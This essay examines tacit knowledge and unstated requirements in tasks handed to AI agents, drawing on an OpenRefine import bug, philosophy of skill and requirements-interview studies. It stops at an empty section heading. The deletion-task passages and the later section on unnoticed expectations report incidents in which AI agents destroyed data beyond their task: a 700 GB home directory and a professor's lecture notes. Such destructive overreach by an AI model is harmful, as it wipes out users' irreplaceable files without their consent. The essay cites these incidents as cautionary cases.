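# Tacit Knowledge, Implicit Requirements and the Limits of Instructions for AI Agents

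## What does a delegated task leave unsaid?

People who delegate a task say only part of what they expect. Philosophers have studied the rest as *tacit knowledge*, which guides what a person does but which the person has not put into words, or cannot. Software engineers face this problem when they build what a customer asked for and then learn that the customer wanted something else. To address it, they developed *requirements engineering*, the work of finding out, recording and checking what a system must do. Today people often delegate tasks to an *agent*, an AI system that works through many actions, such as editing files or operating a computer, with little supervision.

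### A bug report from OpenRefine

OpenRefine is a free program for cleaning up messy tables of data. Its users load their tables from text files, commonly in one of two formats: commas separate the cells of a row in a CSV file, and tabs separate them in a TSV file. Cells often carry stray spaces at the beginning or end, and a setting named trimStrings controls whether the program strips those spaces on loading. Somebody noticed that with TSV files the spaces vanished even when the setting was off. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, a benchmark for coding agents, print the complaint in ten words: "TSV import incorrectly removes boundary whitespace when trimStrings is disabled." (They may have shortened it, since the requests in their collection average about 300 words.)

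OpenRefine reads the file with a ready-made component that strips spaces automatically. In the branch of the code that handles TSV files, the accepted fix adds two lines that turn off the stripping, one for the start of a cell and one for the end. A new test checks that the spaces are kept.

The complaint does not mention CSV files, yet Zhou and colleagues list as a requirement that the fix affect only TSV import and leave CSV import unchanged. A developer could easily break that rule. According to the project's notes, *Changes for 3.4*, the whitespace option was added to an importer that serves both formats, so someone who thought the complaint was about whitespace in general and edited the shared part could change both.

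People rely on how OpenRefine imports CSV files. Data Carpentry's *Importing Data to OpenRefine* has learners load a CSV file of rodent records with trimming switched off, because one of its examples needs the leading spaces. Library Carpentry's *Importing data into OpenRefine* recommends switching trimming on, so that "English" followed by a stray space does not count as a different value from "English". A patch that fixed the TSV problem but broke either lesson would be unacceptable. In the grading that Zhou and colleagues use, a patch fails if it breaks even one test that passed before.

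In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) consider an agent told to "Delete old documents to free up space". The quickest way to comply is to start with the largest old files. But Sirdeshmukh and Wetter point out that the device's owner does not want it to delete projects still in progress or files that exist nowhere else.

Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reported that a developer wanted to remove junk that was taking up disk space, and the developer's AI assistant erased 700 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* appears to describe the same incident and attributes the loss to a collision between variables in the code. The case therefore shows how much damage a deletion task can do, but it is poor evidence that the assistant misread what its user wanted.

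### The terms, applied to the two tasks

The *requester* is the person who hands over the task, such as the person who filed the OpenRefine complaint or the owner of the full disk. A *requirement* is a condition that the result or the way of working must meet for the requester to accept it. Preserving the spaces in a TSV file is a requirement on the result, while checking for a backup before deleting anything is a requirement on the agent's way of working.

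*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025), the standard glossary for a professional certificate in the field, defines "requirement" in three senses: a need that somebody perceives, a property that a system must have, and a document that records either. The distinction matters in the OpenRefine case because the CSV rule was already a property the program had to have before anyone recorded it in a document.

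An *implicit requirement* is one that the requester holds, or would endorse, but has not stated. The person who complained about TSV files may never load a CSV file and may have no opinion about CSV files. But they matter to the project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept the fix, and to the teachers who use the rodent lesson. The requester only has to agree, once shown the fix's effect on CSV files, that the fix must not cause it.

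*Quality requirements*, which engineers usually call non-functional requirements, concern how well a system works, including its speed, security and maintainability. Nobody who reports the TSV bug adds that a table of a million rows should load as fast as before, or that the next programmer should be able to follow the new code. The owner of the disk would also be unhappy if the clean-up made the computer unusable for a day.

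A *specification* is a written statement of requirements for someone else to build from. The ten-word complaint is a specification with very little detail. A fuller version would add a sentence about CSV, a sample file and the table it should produce. *Elicitation* is the work of drawing requirements out of people, documents and workplaces. So it includes both asking the owner which folders are in use and reading OpenRefine's existing tests before changing the importer.

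Tacit knowledge is harder to define. The owner of the disk can probably tell at a glance which drafts in a folder still matter without having a rule for it, which fits the definition given above. *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) uses a wider definition, common in requirements engineering, under which tacit knowledge is anything a customer knows but does not pass on, for whatever reason. By that definition, a rule about CSV is tacit even if the person who holds it could have typed it in five seconds. The narrower definition still covers several kinds of knowledge, some of which may be impossible to put into words.

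### Four gaps that look alike

When a request lacks something the work turns out to need, whether a longer request would help depends on why that thing is missing.

Sometimes an instruction leaves nothing out, but its words have two meanings. In *non-breaking spaces and trim*, fabius pocus (2022) described loading a text file into OpenRefine that contained "Ciao." followed by a non-breaking space, a character that looks like an ordinary space but has a different code. The option to trim whitespace was on, but the character stayed until the program's trim() command, run after loading, removed it. Another participant confirmed that the option and the command worked differently, so "whitespace" covered different characters in two parts of the same program. The two may now agree, since version 3.7 improved the handling of such characters throughout, according to OpenRefine's *Release notes*.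 In the deletion task, "old" could similarly mean that the owner created the document long ago or has not opened it for a long time.

A definition, or an example with the expected result, resolves an ambiguity, but somebody has to notice it first. Ferrari and colleagues describe why people often don't. They staged 34 interviews in which an analyst questioned people who had ideas for new software, and collected 232 remarks that the analyst found ambiguous. In their account, a listener interprets a remark and then checks that interpretation against everything he already believes about the project. He asks if a wrong interpretation clashes with those beliefs, but if it happens to fit, he carries on without noticing the mistake. Similarly, an agent that takes "old" to mean "created before 2020" and finds plenty of such files gets no sign that the user may have meant something else.

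In other cases the requester knows the requirement but leaves it out, from haste or because it seems too obvious to type. If the person who filed the TSV complaint had compared both formats that morning and seen that CSV import worked, three more words, "change TSV only", would have stated the requirement. Writing more does fix this kind of omission, and templates and checklists help because they remind people of things they can already say.

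Requesters can hold a requirement without noticing it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that was asked to renumber pages and also destroyed a year of lecture notes. No one who asks for new page numbers thinks to add that the notes must be kept, and asking the requester for any further requirements would probably not have brought this one up. People tend to discover such expectations when they see something concrete that violates them, so it helps if the agent shows them the list of files it is about to delete, or a CSV table as it would look after the change, before it acts.

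Confusion can serve the same purpose. When the analyst in the staged interviews admitted that he had not understood, the customer's explanation often brought out knowledge that nobody had thought to ask about. Ferrari and colleagues therefore came to regard ambiguity in conversation as a resource. The evidence is suggestive at best, because one of the three researchers played the analyst in every interview, and they present the interviews as a basis for their categories, not as a rigorous test.

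Expectations that the requester hasn't noticed also leave traces in the workplace, where a careful reader can find them without asking the requester. A contributor to OpenRefine once noticed such an expectation and recorded it in a test, explaining that anyone who later tried to fix the apparent bug would "realize this use case should be preserved".

The remaining gap arises when the requester has not yet decided what they want. The TSV complaint is about loading files. In a post on the project's forum, *Export to .csv without trimming whitespace*, another user describes cells that lose a leading line break when OpenRefine saves the table. The user who complained about TSV files didn't say whether the program should also preserve whitespace when saving, and may never have had a view. The owner of the full disk may also be unsure whether ten-year-old drafts are worth the space they take up.

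If a requester has no preference, even a skilled interviewer can't uncover one, and a requester pressed for an answer may make one up. Someone still has to choose, and the person or agent doing the work can help by setting out the options and their drawbacks, or by building a rough version to try. Glinz's glossary covers both approaches, since it notes that elicitation may include the "creation" of requirements and has an entry for throwaway prototypes used to clarify them. Moving the doubtful drafts to another disk also works, because it frees the space and postpones the decision.

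These differences are easy to miss when a specification is called "complete". In the glossary, a document that covers several requirements is complete to the degree that it contains "all known requirements" relevant to its scope. A specification can fully meet that standard while the requester still has choices to make and expectations that have never come to mind. Anyone who says that complete specifications are possible, or impossible, therefore has to say which gaps such a specification would close.

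It is not always possible to tell these gaps apart afterwards. Zhou and colleagues had a language model reconstruct the CSV rule from the original discussion, the code and the accepted fix. After further checks, two authors reviewed the result. The reconstruction is decent evidence of what the accepted solution had to do, but it doesn't show whether the requester had CSV in mind and thought it too obvious to mention, assumed it without thinking, or had never considered it.

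### Colleagues and agents as readers

Software projects have decades of experience with specifications for human developers, much of it discouraging. Whether people have been unable to write complete specifications for one another, and whether the same limit applies to the instructions they now write for agents, are both empirical questions. Some specifications may have been complete enough for their purpose, and the limit need not apply to agents, since they read differently from people.

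People normally leave things out when they talk. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) observe in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that tacit knowledge spares speakers from spelling everything out, as long as both sides share an understanding of what is left unsaid. Without that shared understanding, they misunderstand each other. How well a short request works therefore depends partly on who reads it.

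A human colleague usually shares a workplace with the requester. Even at NASA, according to the essay *tl;dr* (2024), engineers share important knowledge about their field informally, and some of what they don't write down is lost when they leave. A developer may know that teachers rely on CSV import because someone mentioned it over lunch. An agent has only the request, the files it may open and any standing instructions, but it can search a large body of code in minutes, and it was trained on a lot of text about what people usually want from software and their files.

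A developer who once broke CSV import, and heard about it from angry users, will check it the next time without being told. But an agent may begin each task with no record of the previous one, unless its operators have given it a store of past work or a *context file*, a standing document of instructions that a coding agent reads before each task. Someone has to decide what goes into that file, and they can only write down what they have noticed.

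Readiness to ask questions also matters. In *Handshaking with Implementation Proposals*, Fricker, Gorschek and colleagues report that misunderstandings arise when product managers just hand developers a specification, and that negotiating an agreement overcomes them. Agents can also ask questions if the people who deploy them allow it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter do not allow questions in their test because they have in mind assistants that run in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome. A human developer who was new to the project and had nobody to consult about the OpenRefine complaint would also have had to work out the CSV rule from the code and its tests.

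## Can everything a person knows be put into words?

The owner of the full disk can pick out the drafts that still matter, but an agent would need a rule, a list or some examples. He might be able to work out a rule in an afternoon, or perhaps no rule captures what he does when he glances at a folder. Several twentieth-century philosophers and sociologists argued that written statements always leave something out. Some of their arguments concern what a writer cannot say, and others what a reader must already be able to do.

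### Clues that people use but cannot list

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, developed his account of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) argues for this from ordinary eyesight.

When a man moves his finger toward and away from his face, the image in his eye grows and shrinks, yet he sees a finger of constant size. He relies on clues such as the tension in his eye muscles and the objects at the edge of his view, without attending to them. If he looks through a pinhole that hides the surroundings, the finger seems to swell as it comes closer, so he must have been using the surroundings to judge its size. Polanyi calls the man's awareness of the clues *subsidiary* and his awareness of the finger *focal*, and says that the man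 attends from the clues to the finger.

People often can't say what clues they rely on. They can recognise a friend's face among a million others but usually can't tell how they do it. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in a lung X-ray. Their teachers can show them many examples, but Polanyi holds that each student has to discover for himself something the teacher could not tell him. Paying attention to the clues can also spoil the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and seizes up. An expert who tries to explain his work while doing it may have the same trouble.

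Polanyi cites a 1949 experiment as support. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not say which syllables they were when questioned. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the result for several years and accepted it in 1960.

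The experiment shows that people can know something without being able to put it into words. But the experimenters had to know which syllables to follow with a shock, so they could have printed those syllables on a card. When one person cannot state what he knows, someone else may still be able to.

Polanyi's bicycle example addresses this, because there the statement exists and is of no use to the learner. A cyclist who starts to tip over has to steer a curve towards the side he is falling to. If *α* is the angle of imbalance and *v* his speed, the radius *r* of the curve should follow

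*r* ∝ *v*² / *α*

A cyclist who starts to fall keeps his balance by steering into a curve. At twice the speed the curve has to be four times as wide, and at twice the angle of imbalance it has to be half as wide. Nobody learns to ride by memorizing this rule, and Polanyi calls such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". He makes the same point with spectacles that swap left and right. The wearer knows that he only has to swap the sides back, but he is still helpless for days.

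Polanyi imagines someone who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. This person still has to find the parts of a real car that match the illustrations, then sit at the wheel and try the operations until the text moves to the back of his mind. Polanyi argues that every explicit statement depends in this way on someone who understands and applies it, and concludes that "wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

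That conclusion is about readers, whereas the example of the face is about writers. A requester who can't say how he recognises a draft worth keeping has a writer's difficulty, and someone else might be able to help him describe it. The learner driver would still have to practise even if the manual contained everything its author knew.

### Rules for using rules

Two decades earlier, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had concentrated on the reader's side. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) asks what a clever chess player knows that a stupid opponent does not. Suppose the clever player passes on every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and the opponent memorises them all. The opponent may still play stupidly, because he may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, may not see that it fits the position, or may not know how to apply it.

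One might answer that he lacks a further piece of information, namely a rule for choosing among the maxims. Ryle's main argument is that this answer never comes to an end:

1. Suppose that acting intelligently always means first considering a rule and then carrying it out.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. They can pick an irrelevant one, for instance.
3. By the supposition, then, considering a rule well means first considering another rule about how to do that.
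4. The other rule needs the same treatment, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

He adds a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher supplies an extra premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The pupil writes it down and still doesn't see it. Another premise about the enlarged set would be no more likely to help. The pupil lacks the ability to draw a conclusion, and having more premises is not the same as having that ability.

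Ryle grants that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he thinks written rules are useful to people who are still learning. He also observes that giving advice is a separate skill, which requires the ability to abstract, to express and to impress. Someone may know how to behave and still be bad at telling others how. So an excellent programmer or cook may write poor instructions because they lack this second skill.

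Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a similar difficulty that can arise even when nobody is being stupid. A pupil who has learned to write a number series by repeatedly adding 2 does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he says that he went on in the same way. The examples he had seen don't rule this out, since none went past 1000.

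The teacher could state the rule more carefully, but the learner would still have to apply it. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, recounts a variation by the sociologist Harry Collins. Told to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2, someone might write 82, 822, 8222, because putting another 2 on the end is, in a sense, adding 2. A further clause would exclude that reading, but its words would be open to odd readings too, so the wording of a rule can't fully determine how to apply it.

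Explanations don't always fall short and leave listeners to guess the rest. Wittgenstein has an imaginary objector claim that they do, and replies, "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." He adds that a doubt may be possible in certain circumstances without anybody actually having it. Thornton gives the example of a stop sign, which leaves regular drivers in no doubt. They share a custom of using such signs, so they don't need a second sign to explain the first.

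### What readers add

Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist, asked students to write out everything a short conversation had meant, the kind of complete explanation that Wittgenstein's example makes seem hopeless. The students found that each addition needed more explanation, though the people in the conversation had managed without any of it. An account of everything two people meant has no natural stopping point, but someone who only wants to know where to meet them needs just the address.

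Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* describes another of Garfinkel's experiments, which shows how much readers add to what they are told. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found advice in the answers. One asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, got a "no", and reported that the counsellor had told him not to. When two answers clashed, students decided that the counsellor had changed his mind after learning more, had some deeper purpose, or had meant something different by the earlier answer.

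The listeners Ferrari and colleagues describe misread a real remark without noticing. Garfinkel's students went further and understood advice that nobody had given. A reader who says an instruction is perfectly clear may therefore have supplied much of its meaning himself, and his confidence is weak evidence that he supplied the meaning the writer intended.

Readers' contributions are also why short instructions work at all. Suchman compares a plan to a map. The mapmaker can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will see it, and a plan can be brief because the person carrying it out can look at the circumstances. The traveller still has to match the map to the ground, and he cannot learn how from the map alone. Suchman thought this an intractable problem for anyone who tries to settle in advance what instructions will mean in every situation. It is less of a problem for a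 developer who reads the complaint about TSV files and can then open the importer to see what else passes through it.

### Three reasons for silence

Collins came to these questions by watching scientists fail at a task despite having good instructions. Thornton recounts that in the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that laboratories in the United States already had working. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and all who succeeded had got something essential from personal contact. Even a scientist who had built one working laser had trouble making a second.

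Collins used the term "tacit knowledge" for what the written sources lacked, and decades later decided that he had been treating several different things as one. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to reviewers of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts them by why people leave them unsaid.

Some knowledge is *relational*, which Collins describes as "tacit for no deep reason". It goes unspoken because one person is keeping a secret from another, or does not realise what the other needs to know. Much of what the laser builders learned from one another was of this sort, and Collins thinks that people can easily make it explicit, "at least a bit at a time". A requester has relational tacit knowledge if they find it too obvious to mention that CSV import must stay the same, or if it has never occurred to them that a developer might change it. The words "a bit at a time" matter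 because a requester who could state any one such expectation, if somebody raised it, might still be unable to list them all.

The lasers also show that observers can easily credit people with knowledge they do not have. A laser's top lead had to be short because its inductance mattered. Early builders got this right by copying existing designs, without knowing why it mattered. Thornton doubts that this counts as tacit knowledge, since apparently nobody knew about the lead, even tacitly. If he is right, interviewing the builders at that stage would have been useless, and somebody had to study the lasers to find the requirement. They could then explain it to the next builder in one sentence.

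*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains. Skilled touch typists, for example, slow down if they consciously follow the rules by which they learned. According to Thornton, Collins attributes this to how humans work rather than to the task of typing. A machine could type from explicit rules, and a robot with fast reactions might ride a bicycle using Polanyi's formula. Collins therefore believes that people can in principle make somatic knowledge explicit, though this may take scientific research and the result may not help a human learner.

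Henry gives a medical example in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*. Suppose a patient's rash depends on slight changes in her temperature and in the antibodies in her blood. She cannot tell the doctor exactly when the rash began or how it has changed, because she can barely sense the temperature changes and cannot sense antibodies at all. But doctors could build an instrument to record both, and might even derive an equation that predicts the rash.

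The remaining kind, *collective* tacit knowledge, lies in a society's practices and changes with them. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that they cannot judge how far a finished loaf may deviate from the ideal and still be acceptable. In his other example, a martial artist could win by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but this would not be a right move, because the people who practise the art decide which moves are right. A requester who asks for a polite reply to an angry customer relies on this kind of knowledge, since what sounds polite varies by place and changes over time.

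Collins says that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He allows that some genius may one day explain social life scientifically, in which case it too would become explicable. (He has also used the idea to argue that machines lack something people have, and economists discuss a related thought about automation as Polanyi's paradox.)

People can judge particular cases without a general rule. In a study by Henry and colleagues, patients and doctors watched and commented on recordings of their own appointments. One patient said she was satisfied because her doctor was much kinder than the last one. Her judgment relied on a sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor, which Henry thinks nobody could turn into a universal formula for predicting satisfaction. Similarly, a requester who cannot define a polite reply can usually say that a particular draft is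 too cold.

A single task normally involves all three kinds of knowledge, and Collins objects when readers assign a whole craft to one of them. A baker may forget to mention that the left-hand oven runs hot, feel with his hands when the dough is ready, and know which loaves the neighbourhood will buy. The three kinds feel alike to the people involved, so the baker's sense that he can't explain something is a poor guide to whether he could.

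### Objections

If knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, it may seem that the fact could in principle be written down. In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) defend the premise that knowing how is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and if she grasps that way practically, as something to do.

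To defend this position, they have to stop Ryle's regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, the regress needs two premises besides the view under attack. The first is that anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it, and the second is that anyone who uses knowledge of a fact contemplates that fact. Stanley and Williamson accept the first premise only for intentional actions. Digesting lunch, for example, is something a person does without using any knowledge of how to digest.

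Noë, who rejects their view, explains in *Against Intellectualism* what they hope to gain from this restriction. It makes the premise about contemplation hard to defend. If contemplating a fact is a deliberate act, people plainly use facts without it. For example, they open doors without dwelling on the fact that the handle turns. If contemplation happens by itself, it isn't an intentional action, so it requires no further knowledge how and the regress stops.

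This reply may partly miss Ryle's point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he used "knowing that" to mean considering recipes or other instructions in order to guide one's actions. He denied that people must consult such instructions before they can act intelligently, and someone could agree with that and still hold that skill consists in knowing facts. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls Stanley and Williamson's proposal highly contested and notes that philosophers on both sides have since put forward alternatives.

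Someone who writes instructions can leave open whether knowing how to do something means knowing a fact. Even if the cyclist knows a fact, she may be able to express it only by saying "like this" while she rides. If Stanley and Williamson's theory is right, Ryle's chess player would still lose, and the cyclist's knowledge would be factual but no easier to explain in a letter.

Thornton's criticism of Collins bears more directly on instructions. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins explains the explicit in terms of "strings", physical things with patterns on them, such as ink on paper or sound waves in air. For Collins, ways of making something explicit include explaining a process scientifically and building a machine that carries it out. Thornton points out that, on this account, building a robot that rides a bicycle would make every cyclist's knowledge a little less tacit, even though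 nothing about the cyclists had changed. Thornton thinks Collins has confused the task with people's knowledge of it. A skilled typist, a beginner hunting for the keys and a typing machine all carry out the same task, but the typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, the beginner follows explicit rules, and the machine has no knowledge.

The objection seems right. When Collins says that somatic knowledge can become explicit, he means that somebody might someday explain or mechanise the process. That doesn't imply that the person who has the skill could describe it in a message. Collins's version of the question is still worth asking, because a requester who can't describe a task may be able to pass on a description that somebody else has written.

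In *Eliciting Tacit Knowledge with a Grammar-Targeted Interview Method*, Zappavigna (2007) argues that Polanyi underestimated language. People reveal a lot of what they know through grammatical habits they are unaware of, and a trained interviewer can follow these up. One habit is turning an activity into a noun. An office manager who mentions "the clean-up of old documents" has not said who does it, when, or what happens to the documents. The manager very likely knows, though, and the interviewer can ask. The interviewer also listens for vague words such as "system" and "good", expressions such as "should" or "usually", and sentences that obscure who is acting.

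Zappavigna tried the method in three corporate studies, one of them on requirements analysis, and compared it with ordinary interviews about content. The grammatical questions made people's speech less compressed. Zappavigna concludes from this that the method made tacit knowledge visible, and proposes replacing Polanyi's slogan with "we tell more than we realise we know".

That result is encouraging for anyone who has to get requirements from people, but it doesn't refute Polanyi. Fuller sentences suggest that interviewees said more, but comparing grammar cannot by itself establish that what they added was correct or that little remained unsaid. The method also suits knowledge that already shows in how people talk, so it should work well for relational knowledge but is unlikely to help a cyclist describe how she balances.

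### Sufficient for whom?

The regress arguments show that no text is complete without a competent reader. Polanyi claimed that explicit knowledge always rests on tacit knowledge, which Collins puts more plainly as "strings must be interpreted before they are meaningful". However long a set of instructions is, the reader has to understand the last sentence without further help and see that it applies to the case at hand.

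The examples of Ryle's chess player, Carroll's pupil and Wittgenstein's pupil don't prove that instructions always fail. Each is an imaginary reader who lacks exactly the ability that the text requires. Together they show only that for every text there could be a reader who goes wrong. To prove that instructions are hopeless for some actual reader, one would have to show that this reader goes wrong with every text.

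People also often follow written instructions successfully. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, discusses someone who assembles an IKEA bed for the first time, probably guided by the instruction sheet. A very handy person may manage without the sheet, but it would not be enough for a buyer who cannot match the drawings to the parts. Whether the sheet contains enough therefore depends on who will use it.

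You have to try a text with a particular reader to find out whether it is enough for them. The British laser builders were trained scientists, and the published papers were not enough for them. The right sentence about the top lead would have removed one obstacle. No sentence will make a beginner balance on a bicycle, though one may be enough for a cyclist who only needs directions. A request for a polite reply can be enough for someone who has worked with the same customers for years, while a newcomer from another country may have to guess what counts as polite.

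A text also only has to rule out the readings that its reader might actually adopt and that would lead to work the requester rejects. It doesn't have to settle every doubt a philosopher could raise. Instructions for fixing the TSV importer, for example, can leave the variable names open, because the maintainers would accept several choices.

A text is *sufficient* for a given reader and task if the reader can reliably do the task in a way the requester accepts, using the text, what they already know, and what they can find out while working. The definition includes "reliably" because a reader can guess right once by luck. The ten-word complaint about TSV files may be sufficient for a maintainer who remembers that CSV files pass through the same code, but insufficient for a newcomer who does not think to check.

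## Why do people fail to state requirements they already hold?

One sentence about CSV files could have kept a newcomer to OpenRefine from breaking them, and somebody on the project could probably have written it. Requirements engineers use the term *unknown known* for something one person knows but hasn't told another. The term adds a fourth category to the known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns that Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, distinguished at a press briefing in 2002.

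### Who knows what

Requirements engineering usually involves a *customer*, who wants some software, and an *analyst*, who asks questions and writes down the requirements. Information that matters to the software falls into four classes. The examples come from interviews that Ferrari and colleagues staged.

| Class | Customer | Analyst | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Has the information and passes it on | Has it too | An art historian wants software that helps match paintings to artists |
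| Known unknown | Has it but has not expressed it | Knows or suspects that the customer has it | An official knows how her office monitors EU-funded projects, and the analyst knows he must ask |
| Unknown known | Has it but does not pass it on | Does not suspect that it exists | Many of the photographs the art historian needs exist only on paper |
| Unknown unknown | Lacks it | Lacks it | Neither of them thinks about certification for a new kind of lift |

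Information can change class during a conversation. While the paper archive remains an unknown known, the analyst has no reason to wonder what form the photographs are in. Once he does wonder, the archive becomes a known unknown, and he can ask about it.

Customers leave out relevant information for several reasons. Some withhold it on purpose because they expect to gain by it. The owner of the full disk, for example, may not want to tell the office technician that a third of the space holds holiday videos. Others don't realise that anyone could use what they know. The owner may not think to mention that his accountant still needs the invoices from 2019. Some try to explain but can't find the words, as when the owner recognises the drafts at a glance but can't say how. People can also know something without realising it. If the owner starts every new contract by copying an old one, he may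 never have noticed how much he relies on the old files.

A promise of discretion might get him to mention the holiday videos, and a question about taxes might get him to mention the invoices. Neither would get him to mention the contracts, which someone would be more likely to discover by watching him write one. Ferrari and colleagues could learn little about deliberate silence because their customers had come to describe their own ideas and had no obvious reason to hide anything.

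### The photo archive

Gervasi and colleagues devised a more exact way to describe what goes missing between two people, and Ferrari and colleagues adapted it to interviews. It uses four predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of a piece of information:

- *Relevant*: the information matters to the system under discussion.
- *Accessible*: a given person can use the information in reasoning, acting or deciding.
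- *Expressible*: the customer can get the information across in a given remark.
- *Articulated*: the customer does express the information in that remark.

Let *s* be something the customer says and *u* a connected piece of information that stays unsaid. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", *u* is tacit under these conditions:

tacit(*u*) = relevant(*u*) ∧ accessible(customer, *u*) ∧ ¬expressible(customer, *u*) ∧ articulated(customer, *s*) ∧ ¬accessible(analyst, *u*)

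The customer has relevant information but can't express it properly. He says something related to it, and the analyst doesn't get the information itself.

The conditions apply to the art historian's archive. He knew that specialised archives, called photo libraries, hold pictures of paintings, and what he said about these libraries is *s*. He also knew that many of the pictures he cared about were on undigitised paper, which is *u*. That fact was relevant because software can't compare pictures that nobody has scanned. The historian had access to it, but the analyst did not and assumed that the libraries stored digital files.

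The condition about expressibility is the difficult one. When the analyst finally asked about the format, the historian replied, "Well, a digital archive does not exist!", so he was able to say it. The condition holds only because it concerns a particular remark, and nothing he had said about the libraries could have told the analyst that the pictures were on paper. Ferrari and colleagues define an unknown known as something the customer can in principle express. Their formula therefore does not distinguish people who lack the words from people who see no reason to speak.

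In the same interview, the historian came closer to lacking the words for what he knew. He said that he attributed paintings by the "connoisseurship method", a term the analyst had never heard. When asked, he could explain that it means studying an artist's earlier paintings for style and themes. Polanyi would have doubted that he could also explain how he recognises a style.

The archive came to light when the analyst asked whether the pictures were .jpg or .tiff files. The question worked because the historian could see from it that the analyst had made a wrong assumption. Before answering, the historian asked if the information was important, which suggests that he had left it out because he thought it didn't matter.

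### Misreadings that nobody notices

The customers in these interviews were 7 software engineers and 11 professionals from fields such as agronomy, health care and literature, and the analyst was a computer scientist. For each of the 232 remarks he had found unclear, the researchers discussed among themselves whether clarifying it had revealed something unsaid.

With the software engineers, 59% of the unclear remarks led to an unstated requirement and 12% to an unstated fact about the *domain*, the area of life or work the software is for. With the other professionals, the proportions were nearly reversed, at 15% and 61%. Unstated goals were uncommon in both groups, at 4% and 8%.

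A software engineer who wanted an app for trying out wall colours said that it should change the colour "taking light into account". The analyst had to ask what this meant, and learned that the app should preserve the shading that the room's lighting casts on the walls. The engineer had assumed that the phrase conveyed this requirement. A property appraiser, by contrast, left out a fact about her profession that all her colleagues would know. She mentioned that she needed to know what neighbouring buildings earned in rent, which puzzled the analyst because he thought her job was to estimate selling prices. She explained that she also had to work out what a building could earn if its owner let it.

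The difference between the groups makes sense if speakers leave out what they think their listener already knows. But it also depends on this particular analyst. One who had worked in property would have understood the rents but might have misunderstood something else. Ferrari and colleagues call their figures "merely informative". Most of the interviews with professionals also came later, when the analyst had a first version of the theory and was more alert to misunderstandings.

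Some unclear remarks led analysts to discover things that the customer had apparently not known either. A physician wanted software to reduce unnecessary visits to skin specialists. Later he complained of family doctors who prescribed an antihistamine when the patient needed an antibiotic, which is a different problem. When the analyst pointed this out, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said that the main objective was really to help family doctors recognise when a condition could be severe. Ferrari and colleagues class this as an unknown unknown, but it is hard to be sure, because in ten seconds the physician could have recalled an aim he already had or formed a new one.

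In all these cases the analyst noticed that he had not understood, but in two other interviews he did not notice. A customer who wanted a new kind of windscreen wiper said it could have voice control or "tap control", and the analyst pictured a driver tapping with his hand. A mother who wanted an automatic swing for her baby said its movement should change, because her daughter liked novelty. The analyst thought she meant its speed and did not ask.

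Both readings were wrong, and the errors came to light only by luck. The first customer went on to say that he didn't want to use his hands, and he turned out to mean making a tapping sound with his voice. The mother later described a sequence of three movements in one direction and two in another, which showed that she had been thinking of direction. If she had stopped talking earlier, the analyst would have confidently recorded a requirement for variable speed.

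A misunderstanding that nobody notices can be worse than an omission. A customer who hasn't mentioned something may still do so later. But if she has mentioned it and the analyst has misunderstood, both believe that he knows it, so she has no reason to repeat it and he has no reason to ask. Information that would have become a known known is now an unknown known. If he doesn't understand a remark at all, he at least knows that he is missing something.

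In 1% of the cases with software engineers and 7% of those with the other professionals, the analyst misread a remark without noticing, and the mistake surfaced later in the conversation. The researchers could count only the misreadings that surfaced, so the real number may be much higher. In one group 91% of the unclear remarks brought out something new, and in the other 96% did, but these figures also need caution because the remarks were mostly ones that had made the analyst stop and ask. He caught some of his misreadings by summarising what he had heard and letting the customer correct him.

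That method also works only if the customer has said something connected with the missing knowledge, because the analyst can't misunderstand a subject that never comes up.

### Coffee with the captain

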